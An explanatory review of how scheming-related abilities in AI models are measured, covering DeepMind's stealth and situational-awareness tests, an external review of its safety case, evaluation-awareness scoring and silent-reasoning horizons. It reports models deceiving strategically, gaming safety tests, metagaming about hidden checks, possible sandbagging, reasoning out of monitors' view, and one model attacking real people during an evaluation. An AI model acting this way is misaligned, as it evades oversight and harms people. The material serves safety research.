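The models of May 2025 included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the eleven awareness tests, three were passed by at least one model, two were solved only rarely, and six were never solved. In the stealth tests, the best models showed some ability to nudge a person towards a wrong hiring decision and to handle simple one-step tasks, but they struggled to plan over several steps. DeepMind concluded that these models were incapable of causing severe harm by scheming in real deployment, even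 if they were misaligned.

A total of two out of five may be less reassuring than it looks, because the models did relatively well at sabotaging decisions, which is one of the three kinds of harm in DeepMind's argument. A model that is good at misleading decision-makers and poor at everything else would have a low total but much of the stealth it needed for that kind of harm. The individual test results are therefore more informative than the total.

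Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gave results for a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, which had 50 attempts at the tests. It solved one of four stealth tests and three of eleven awareness tests. It did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it did much worse on the oversight pattern test. The stealth scores of the two models, 2 of 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 4 for the newer model, can't be cleanly compared, because the report mentions five stealth tests in one place and four in another, and scores the newer model out of four.

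Google DeepMind also used these low scores to interpret evidence about propensity. Outside evaluators had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind accepted that this could affect users in rare situations, but judged it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. If the suite had underestimated either ability, that judgement would also have been too optimistic.

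Outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps. DeepMind's stealth tests had shown no overall improvement. Both findings can be true because sabotaging research takes research skill as well as stealth, so a model can become more dangerous even if its stealth score does not improve.

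The awareness scores changed quickly. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card from February, reports that the model succeeded almost every time on three awareness tests that no other model had solved consistently. DeepMind ran the tests in Deep Think mode, which gives the model more time to reason, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. The model's results on other awareness tests were inconsistent and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's, so DeepMind judged that it had not reached the alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous.

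The inability argument needs only one missing ability, so it can still hold after models pass the awareness tests, but it then depends entirely on their lack of stealth. DeepMind expected the argument to fail eventually as models became more capable, and planned to rely on monitoring their chains of thought after that.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April, formally covers the two abilities, which earlier reports had treated as an exploratory area with no explicit criteria for accepting risk. The revised framework sets a "Tracked Capability Level", which a model reaches when its situational awareness and stealth are good enough that DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control without further safeguards. DeepMind will then periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside the company.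 The assessment may consider the model's propensities and the defences around the model. If DeepMind finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

The new level defines stealth as the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms". This is a lower bar than the top human-level stealth in the 2025 argument, though the framework also uses the level for a lesser degree of harm, which it calls significant rather than severe. A model could therefore reach the tracked level and still count as unable to cause severe harm under the 2025 argument. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes the assessment against the tracked level in a chapter on loss of control, along with a broader assessment of loss-of-control risks and a separate assessment of alignment.

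### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes a review of the 2025 argument by a team from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for testing whether a safety argument leaves any credible doubt that could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the logic of each step, independently worked out possible routes to severe harm, weighed the test results and wrote three counter-cases against important parts of the argument. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and was able to comment on a draft.

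The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to favour their own conclusion. They also praised DeepMind for publishing the tests and for being unusually explicit about its reasoning.

#### Whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth

The reviewers' most important objection was that the threshold for stealth is too high. DeepMind's case includes the claim that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents in response. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and the reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost it over $460 million.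 In both accidents, a single change got through ordinary controls and did the damage without anyone needing skill at hiding it.

The Knight Capital case is weaker than the reviewers suggest. Their threshold for severe harm included losses above $1 billion from a single incident, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. The reviewers had set this threshold themselves because DeepMind had not given one and had written elsewhere that society should decide it. The CrowdStrike incident does meet the threshold. It shows that default oversight can let through a change with severe consequences, which is enough to refute the claim as DeepMind worded it. But because it was an honest mistake, it does not show that a scheming model could cause similar harm on purpose. DeepMind could defend a narrower claim, that default oversight stops people who deliberately try to cause severe harm. It would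 then need evidence about such people, and the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy.

That analogy has another weakness. Serious sabotage by employees may be rare partly because few employees want to commit it, and those few are afraid of being caught. If so, the historical record is weaker evidence of how well oversight works than DeepMind assumed. A misaligned model might want to commit sabotage and not be afraid of being caught.

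DeepMind had acknowledged that the high bar holds only if default oversight works about as well on AI systems as on people, and said it would need to reassess the case as deployments departed from that assumption. The reviewers doubted that the assumption holds even now. AI systems work faster and at larger scale than employees, copies of the same model may make the same errors, and the volume of their output may exceed what people can check. People who check this work also get tired and come to trust automation. DeepMind's caveat correctly identifies what the argument depends on, but it is not evidence that DeepMind's own oversight was good enough.

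#### Harm without situational awareness

The reviewers also questioned whether basic situational awareness is the right minimum. They found that DeepMind's cited sources support the weaker claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. They also described how severe harm could occur without awareness or misalignment, if employees hand over more and more safety work to capable models until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a failure.

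This objection succeeds against the broad version of DeepMind's claim but not the narrow one. The narrow version, which is the subject of much of the 2025 paper, concerns severe harm via scheming, and gradual over-reliance on an aligned model is not scheming. The broad version is the main claim in the safety case diagram, that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which does not mention scheming. The reviewers understood the broader wording to be intentional, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm in any case. A developer who relies on the narrow claim needs a separate argument about accidents and over-reliance.

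In another of the reviewers' scenarios, a misaligned model weakens safety systems through its routine work, and a later, more capable model exploits the weakness. The reviewers thought this would probably require situational awareness but not stealth, because people could not check everything the model produced. They rated the scenario's plausibility as low to moderate, but rising. It challenges DeepMind's position more directly, because the model deliberately acts on its misalignment without needing stealth, one of the two abilities DeepMind treats as necessary.

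#### How much the tests show

Barrett and colleagues thought the awareness tests were narrow and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggests. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached a similar conclusion about awareness. They did not quantify these judgements because the required probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlap.

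Google DeepMind's later results are consistent with the worry that the tests are too narrow. Many of the awareness tests require the model to notice a constraint on itself and remove it. Gemini 3.1 Pro became almost perfect on three awareness tests at about the same time but remained inconsistent on others, which would make sense if those three largely measured the same skill. In that case, passing all three would be weaker evidence of general situational awareness than passing three tests of different skills, and failing them would be weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Google DeepMind had described this research as nascent and called its tests of AI research ability a more mature way of managing misalignment risk.

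The reviewers added that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which matters particularly for a case built on low scores.

#### The model and the system around it

A deployed agent usually has tools, access to documents and sometimes a memory of earlier sessions. Barrett and colleagues modelled such a system as eleven components, including the people who review its work, and wrote that DeepMind's tests cover only the language model. They argued that an agent could learn about its surroundings from its instructions, its tools and repeated interactions, so it would need less situational awareness of its own than DeepMind tests for. The same surroundings might also reduce the stealth it needed.

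This objection identifies a real gap, though the reviewers overstate it in places. In one passage, they say DeepMind assumes that awareness, like stealth, must be at top human level, but DeepMind's argument requires only basic awareness. DeepMind also tested Gemini 3 Pro with scaffolds, supporting software that helped the model reason, reflect and plan, though this is still different from letting an agent accumulate information over weeks of work. Google DeepMind now says it seeks to test models with the kind of scaffolding and other support that people are likely to build around them. For awareness, this would mean including memory in the tests wherever the deployed system has it.

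#### How long the conclusion lasts

According to the reviewers, DeepMind limited its conclusion to "immediate successors" of the tested models within four months. They objected that DeepMind had not tied this period to any measurable criteria, and that the safety case relies on models lacking abilities that developers are actively trying to improve. Developers have reason to improve them, since users benefit from a model that understands its situation and plans well.

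The scores support this objection. In the three months between the Gemini 3 Pro report and the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, success on three awareness tests went from unreliable to almost certain. The conclusion could still hold because stealth had not improved, but four months was not a generous margin for awareness. DeepMind's policy is to test at regular intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. This is a better safeguard than a fixed expiry date if the routine checks pick up jumps of this kind.

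How serious the objections are depends on how DeepMind used the safety case. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research. In exploratory research, most of the gaps they found would be ordinary limitations, and they wrote that the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing unique to DeepMind. But a stricter standard is justified, because DeepMind cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and later relied on low stealth and awareness when it discounted Gemini 3 Pro's deceptive behaviour.

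### From necessary conditions to a list of tests

An argument about the necessary conditions for scheming gives a reason to include each test in a benchmark suite, regardless of how many organisations already use it. Situational awareness belongs in the suite because, if the argument is right, a model without it could not carry out the kind of scheming that matters most. The argument also indicates what score should cause concern, which a count of existing assessments cannot do. DeepMind's pass mark for stealth is open to dispute, but a reader can see where it came from and what would have to change if oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumed.

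It is harder to show that a narrower ability is necessary for severe harm. DeepMind treats stealth as one requirement, while Anthropic divides it into opaque reasoning, secret keeping and careful choice of when to act. Some of these can substitute for one another. A model that couldn't reason opaquely might still avoid detection if it could control what it wrote, or if nobody read its chain of thought. Stealth as a whole could then be necessary even though no single component was. A low score on one component would provide little evidence about the others, so a suite that divides stealth into parts has to test several of them to support a conclusion about the whole.

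No argument of this kind can prove that the list of abilities is complete, but some omissions matter more than others. If successful scheming also requires long autonomous work and the developer leaves that out, the safety case is still valid, because the developer has only missed another ability the model might lack. It is more damaging to miss a route to harm that does not require the listed abilities. In the reviewers' scenario, for example, a model does not need stealth because people cannot keep up with its output. Developers have to find such routes by analyzing the deployment, since rerunning the existing tests would not reveal them. Some of these routes will call for adding another ability to the suite. Others, such as over-reliance on a well-behaved model, depend on how people use AI, and no test of the model alone can measure them.

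## Tests of what a model knows about itself and its situation

DeepMind's agent tests infer a model's awareness from what it does. A more direct method is to ask the model questions about itself, or show it a transcript and ask where the transcript came from, then score the answers against known facts. These tests are cheap enough to run on many models.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, July 2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories.

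| Category | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Facts | Know facts about itself, such as which model it is |
| Influence | Know how it can and cannot affect the world |
| Introspection | Report on its own processing |
| Stages | Work out whether a text comes from training, testing or real use |
| Self-recognition | Pick out text that it wrote itself |
| ID-leverage | Follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is |
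| Anti-imitation | Avoid simply imitating the human text it learned from |

One question is how many tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) a passage shown to the model would take up. Another is whether the question itself is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior".

The chance score on a multiple-choice task follows from the number of options, so it is 50% when there are two. A human baseline is harder to set because the questions are about the model. The researchers had people answer as if they were language models, which works for questions about what such models can do, but not for questions about which of two passages the respondent wrote.

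All 16 models in the original study beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Scores on general knowledge only partly predicted scores on the dataset. Chat models did better than the same models before their training as assistants, although they were no better at general knowledge. This suggests the dataset measures something that ordinary benchmarks miss. It also shows a weakness in the dataset, since a developer can raise a model's score by teaching it facts about itself, without making it any better at working out its situation from clues.

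The 2024 scores are weak evidence about current models, and the 2026 assessments discussed below do not report new overall scores on the dataset. They focus on evaluation awareness, which was only part of the Stages category but is the part of situational awareness most directly relevant to whether an audit would catch a misaligned model.

### Scoring the ability to recognise a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by collecting transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking the model how likely each one is to come from a test. They then check how well the model's answers separate the two groups.

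The usual score is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve shows what happens as the evaluator lowers the cutoff above which an answer counts as "test": the model catches more of the tests, but also flags more real use by mistake. The area under it has a simple meaning. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, counting ties as half:

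AUC = P(test score > real-use score) + ½ P(test score = real-use score).

Suppose a model gives three test transcripts scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each test transcript with each real one makes nine pairs. The test transcript scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

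Now suppose a much more suspicious model gives the tests 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94, and the real transcripts 0.96, 0.93 and 0.92. It would classify all six as tests at any ordinary cutoff. Its AUC is still 0.89, because the order of the scores is the same. The AUC therefore measures how well a model can tell the two groups apart, regardless of how suspicious it is. This is an advantage for a measure of ability, but it means the AUC cannot show how often the model would mistake real use for a test.

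Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) applied this design in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They assembled 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, including public benchmarks, real conversations and records of agents at work. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Models and people both recognised tests more easily among agent transcripts than among chats. The models were also much better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

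The study established that the ability exists and that a single number, the AUC, can track it, but the AUC depends heavily on the mix of transcripts. A model may recognise a well-known benchmark because it has seen the questions before, which would raise its score but give little evidence of how well it would recognise a new, carefully disguised audit. AUCs are comparable only when the models judged the same transcripts. The finding that humans did better than models dates from 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since.

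### UK AISI's controlled comparison

A model can recognise a test from an unusual task or an unconvincing setting, such as a simulated user who doesn't write like a person. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated these two cues. It covers the sabotage tests of Anthropic models described earlier, along with GPT-5.

The researchers summarised the tasks in records of their own institute's everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They then reran those tasks in a simulated setting, where another model played the user and supplied the results of the agent's actions. Because the tasks are the same, a model comparing the originals with the reruns can tell them apart only by the setting. The researchers also ran their sabotage scenarios in this setting, with the model as a research assistant inside an AI company, so that any additional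 suspicion would come mainly from the task.

The researchers questioned the models in two ways. In the pairwise version, they showed a model two transcripts side by side and asked which was more likely to be a test. In the "post-hoc" version, they loaded a single transcript as though the model had just taken part in it, then asked whether it had been a test. Pairwise accuracy is closely related to the AUC, and the two would be equal if a model scored each transcript separately and always picked the one with the higher score.

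On everyday tasks the models performed close to chance. Most fell below it, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But every model tested in this way judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use, because the task made it clear that they were tests even though the setting was convincing.

Three details limit what the 62% figure shows. GPT-5 did not take part in these comparisons. All the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judge had generated its own simulated transcripts, so the two Opus models might have picked up on differences in writing style. The researchers also did only a little work on the prompts and gave the models no hints about what to look for. A score below chance can even mean that a model noticed a real difference but misinterpreted it, since a model that is right 40% of the time would be right 60%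 of the time if it reversed every answer. The result is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but weaker evidence that these models could not have learned to tell it from the real transcripts.

Making the setting more realistic will not remove clues that come from the task itself. Few people ask a deployed model to help with research that would reduce its own autonomy, so a model that knows how people use it has reason to suspect a test. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the same tasks occur in real use, since the model would be equally suspicious there. That condition does not hold for rare, high-stakes tasks.

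### Recognising a test and mentioning it

The case study also counted how often models mentioned unprompted that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the Opus 4.5 preview. Yet when the researchers asked directly, the Opus preview was slightly better than Sonnet at telling sabotage tests from real use, by 2 to 3 percentage points in some settings.

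The newer model was slightly better at recognising the tests but about half as likely to mention them. An assessor who looked only at how often the models said they suspected a test would have concluded that the newer one was less aware. A benchmark suite therefore needs to record the capability to recognise a test separately from the propensity to mention it.

The rate at which a model voices suspicion also depends on how attempts are counted. In these tests, the model playing the user could rewind the conversation and try a different approach if the tested model became suspicious. If the tested model voices suspicion in the first of three attempts but not in the other two, the case scores 0 if only the last attempt counts, 1 if suspicion in any attempt is enough, and one third if the attempts are averaged. UK AISI reported these measures separately. The rates also depend on how much the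 evaluator can read. UK AISI had the full chain of thought for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5.

It has since become common for models to write that they suspect they are being tested. In December 2026 UK AISI published a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, with results from its pre-release testing of models. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (also reported in 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

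Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

The 96% counts any case in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, even if it then dismissed the idea, so it doesn't measure how well the model recognises tests. It also doesn't show what the model would have written in real use. It can't be compared with Sonnet 4.5's 36.3% to calculate a rate of growth, because the tests were different.

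### Reasoning about how the test works

A model can also reason about how its work might be checked without deciding whether it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written in collaboration with Apollo Research, uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. For example, a model is metagaming if it considers whether hidden checks will run on its code, even if its guess is wrong. This applies whether the model thinks it is in training, in a test or in use by a customer.

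OpenAI traced this reasoning through a stage of its model o3's training that aimed to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment exercises. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, so the model was not calling every test an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. The rise also occurred in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning did not explain it.

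OpenAI found that how often a model mentioned being evaluated depended on its incentives. It told the model that it was in an evaluation. In one version, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other, a score below the threshold would. Mentions of the evaluation increased during training only in the version where a high score would block deployment. Because the model was told in both versions that it was being evaluated, a difference in its ability to recognise a test cannot explain the result. The model evidently mentioned the evaluation more when it had something to gain from thinking about it.

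Later training, including safety training, had very different effects from one test to another:

| Test | Metagaming, late in capability training | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% | – |
| Scoring well when a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Keeping honest logs under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

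The fall in the log test may be a success, but OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. Low rates of voiced awareness are therefore more ambiguous than a low AUC, provided that the model tried its best on the classification task.

The relevant passages were also hard to find. During training the model began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work, and OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to notice. An evaluator who searched for "test" and "evaluation" would have missed some of these passages. In one transcript from the study, the model gave the wrong answer to the Situational Awareness Dataset's question about developer oversight, so a model can apparently reason at length about oversight and still fail a direct question about it.

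### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model might recognise a test and say so without behaving any differently. To find out whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, an evaluator has to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether it acts differently.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested agents at OpenAI on long tasks in which they run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose made a large one, and the correct purpose moved the success rate in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. All six models also did worse in the tests than on comparable decisions in real use, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when tested. The gap was largest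 for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the evaluation.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment that gave Anthropic's models a staged task with a tempting shortcut, with and without the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Adding the line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and used the line that had looked most promising in earlier experiments.

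The two results conflict less than they seem. The line used on Fable 5.2 states that the benchmark measures behaviour, so it reveals part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it is a test. If the purpose is what matters, as OpenAI's results suggest, then a classification test that measures only whether a model can tell a test from real use misses the more important part of the ability. Needham and colleagues' questions about what a test is for come closer to measuring that part.

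Anthropic's own measure tries to capture both a model's awareness of being tested and the influence of that awareness. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judging model then scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This method can detect awareness that the model never mentions, but cheema rightly objects that the percentage doesn't show the direction or size of the effect. It would be the same whether the model became more careful in those transcripts or more reckless because it believed nothing was at stake.

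OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness alongside external validity, the question of whether results from a fixed set of tests carry over to real use. This grouping makes sense because an AUC measures an ability and cannot by itself establish how far a particular test result carries over. Besides fixed tests, the paper's sources of evidence include monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment and adversarial audits.

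### False alarms

A model that suspects every conversation is a test will be right about every test, so measuring whether a model can tell tests from real use requires its rate of suspicion in both. Suppose two models each voice suspicion in 96% of tests, but one also does so in 90% of real conversations and the other in 1%. In an equal mix of tests and real conversations, the first model's suspicions are correct 52% of the time and the second's 99% of the time.

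Real deployments contain far fewer tests than that. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, even the model with a 1% false-alarm rate will be wrong in about 91% of the cases where it flags a conversation as a test.

In real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates are far lower than those in alignment tests, but the comparison is unfair because most real conversations contain nothing to arouse suspicion and the samples came from different models. UK AISI made a fairer comparison by holding the task constant. When questioned afterwards, the models called the real transcripts tests about as often as they did the simulated reruns of the same tasks.

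False alarms also matter for safety, because a misaligned model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would behave well everywhere if it always suspected one. A model that rarely confuses tests with real use is more worrying. A suite should therefore include a measure of discrimination, such as the AUC, instead of relying on how often models say they suspect a test.

A model that suspects every situation is a test is not safe either, because it may decide that harm is permitted because it believes nothing is real. In the July 2026 incident at UK AISI, Mythos 5 was in a cybersecurity evaluation when it tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* found that in reconstructions of the incident, the model frequently reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations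 where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, an answer that would have counted as correct on a question-based test.

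## Tests of reasoning that is not written out

Much of the evidence about evaluation awareness and misbehaviour comes from what models write in their chains of thought. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, said the investigators were "heavily reliant on chain-of-thought". His comment appears in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong commentary from September 2026. *Monitoring Monitorability* compared ways of detecting misbehaviour and found that reading the chain of thought worked better than watching actions alone, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

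A chain of thought can leave out some of a model's reasoning, so how far an assessor can trust it depends on how much the model can work out without writing. If the model has to write out anything that would take a person more than a few minutes, a chain of thought that shows no sign of a plan is good evidence against an elaborate hidden one. It is much weaker evidence if the model can silently do what takes a person 40 minutes.

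Evaluators measure how hard a problem a model can solve without a chain of thought. They also measure how well it can control what it writes in a chain of thought.

### Why long reasoning needs text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, explains why models need to write out long reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce text one token at a time. To choose each token, a transformer runs the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each working on the output of the one before. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only as a written token. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it.

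Suppose a model has 100 layers and each step of a calculation takes five of them. The model can chain at most 20 steps before it has to write something down, so it must write out intermediate results at least twice during a calculation with 60 dependent steps. The limit applies only to steps that depend on one another, because a model can do many independent calculations in parallel in the same layers.

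Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this limit into a quantity that developers could report. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the underlying definition, which is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that avoids every point a person could read. In the example, that path is 100 layers long. The measure depends only on the model's design, so a developer can calculate it before training. However, it gives only an upper limit on silent reasoning, and a model may use its depth poorly. Evaluators also have to test models directly, because two with equal depth can differ greatly in what they solve without writing.

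### The time horizon without a chain of thought

The usual test gives a model problems of varying difficulty and requires it to answer each one immediately. The evaluator records how long each problem takes a person, checks which ones the model solves, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR introduced this method for ordinary tasks, where models can reason and use tools freely.

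The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the time. If t is the human solution time, h the horizon and k a number for how sharply success falls as problems get longer, the chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k].

Suppose a model immediately solves 80 of 100 problems that take a person one minute, and 20 of 100 that take four minutes. The odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short problems and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Two minutes is halfway between one and four on a logarithmic scale, so the curve crosses 50% at h = 2 minutes, and k is also 2. With more than two groups of problems, the results will not lie exactly on any such curve, so the evaluator chooses the h and k that make the observed results most probable.

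| Human solution time | Chance that the model in the example succeeds |
|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 90% |
| 1 minute | 80% |
| 2 minutes | 50% |
| 4 minutes | 20% |
| 6 minutes | 10% |

The model in the example can sometimes solve problems longer than its horizon. It solves one six-minute problem in ten, which matters if a single success could do harm. If a plan required several pieces of silent reasoning to all be correct, the more relevant measure would be the problem length at which the model succeeds 90% of the time, which is only 40 seconds.

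Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* applied the method to a set of easy math problems in December 2025. A forward pass is one run through a model's layers. Greenblatt chose the test because he considers opaque reasoning a key risk factor for scheming. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had been doubling about every nine months.

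A language model estimated the human solution times, so the 3.5-minute figure could be well off. The trend is more robust, because doubling every estimate would double every model's horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. However, an error that grew with difficulty would distort the trend, because newer models' scores come from harder problems.

Evaluators also have to make sure that the model answers without writing out its reasoning. When testers switched off Opus 4.5's extended reasoning on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, its score barely fell. The model had a Python tool and was writing its reasoning in long code comments. Evaluators therefore have to remove such tools and discard any answer that includes written reasoning.

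### Filler tokens

Tests that require an immediate answer may underestimate how much a model can reason silently, because a deployed model usually writes a good deal of text before it acts. Researchers have therefore tested whether adding irrelevant text, called filler tokens, helps. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it does not allow a longer chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

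On some specially designed tasks, models can do as well with a row of dots as with a real chain of thought. Older commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from such filler on common benchmarks, but Opus 4.5 gained a little on relatively easy competition problems. Its score rose from 45% to 51% when a string of numbers preceded the answer. This increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect.

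A gain of six percentage points from filler is too small to change the assessment of Opus 4.5. But older models gained nothing from it, so the benefit may grow in later models, and a benchmark without filler would miss that growth. Running each model both with and without filler would add little to the cost of the test.

### How far GPT-6 Astra departed from the trend

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a far longer horizon than earlier models. Before release, UK AISI measured its horizon at about 30 minutes, and OpenAI included the result in Astra's system card. Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI also examined the subject in their December report on monitorability. According to 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, they found that Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model they had tested earlier got beyond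 about six minutes.

| Model | Measured by | Horizon in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Greenblatt, December 2025 | 3.5 minutes |
| Best model before Astra | UK AISI, December 2026 report | about 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, September 2026 system card | about 30 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, December 2026 report | about 40 minutes |

Greenblatt's trend would have put the leading model at about seven minutes by September 2026, nine months after his post. *Astra is hard to monitor* similarly gives an expected range of five to nine minutes based on Astra's general ability. At one doubling every nine months, going from seven minutes to between 30 and 40 would take another 19 to 23 months. This comparison is rough, because Greenblatt and UK AISI may have used different problems, and a problem that takes a strong student six minutes could take an ordinary person twenty.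 Such differences would not affect the increase from six to 40 minutes within UK AISI's own results.

Contamination could explain part of the jump. If some of the problems were in Astra's training data, it could reproduce their answers without any reasoning. UK AISI warned in the system card that this might have inflated its estimate, and that it had limited time for testing. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test, because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off. Testing on problems written after Astra's training data were collected would largely settle whether contamination contributed to the jump.

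Even an uncontaminated result would not show how well mathematics represents the reasoning that worries an assessor. A competition problem states everything the solver needs and has one correct answer, and training data contain a vast number of similar problems. To plan sabotage, a model would have to work out who checks its actions, what they would notice and which opportunity to take. It may have had much less practice at doing this silently, in which case a 40-minute horizon in mathematics would overstate how well it can plan silently. But an agent can also spread planning over hundreds of actions and use its files and messages as memory, which an immediate-answer test does not allow. The horizon is therefore better for comparing models than for judging how complex a plan a particular model could hide.

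### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

Some of the improvement in silent reasoning comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. The result of this stage is a base model, and perplexity measures how well it predicts. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next in a test text, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N].

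For example, if a model gave the three actual tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but scores are comparable only when the models predict the same text divided into tokens the same way.

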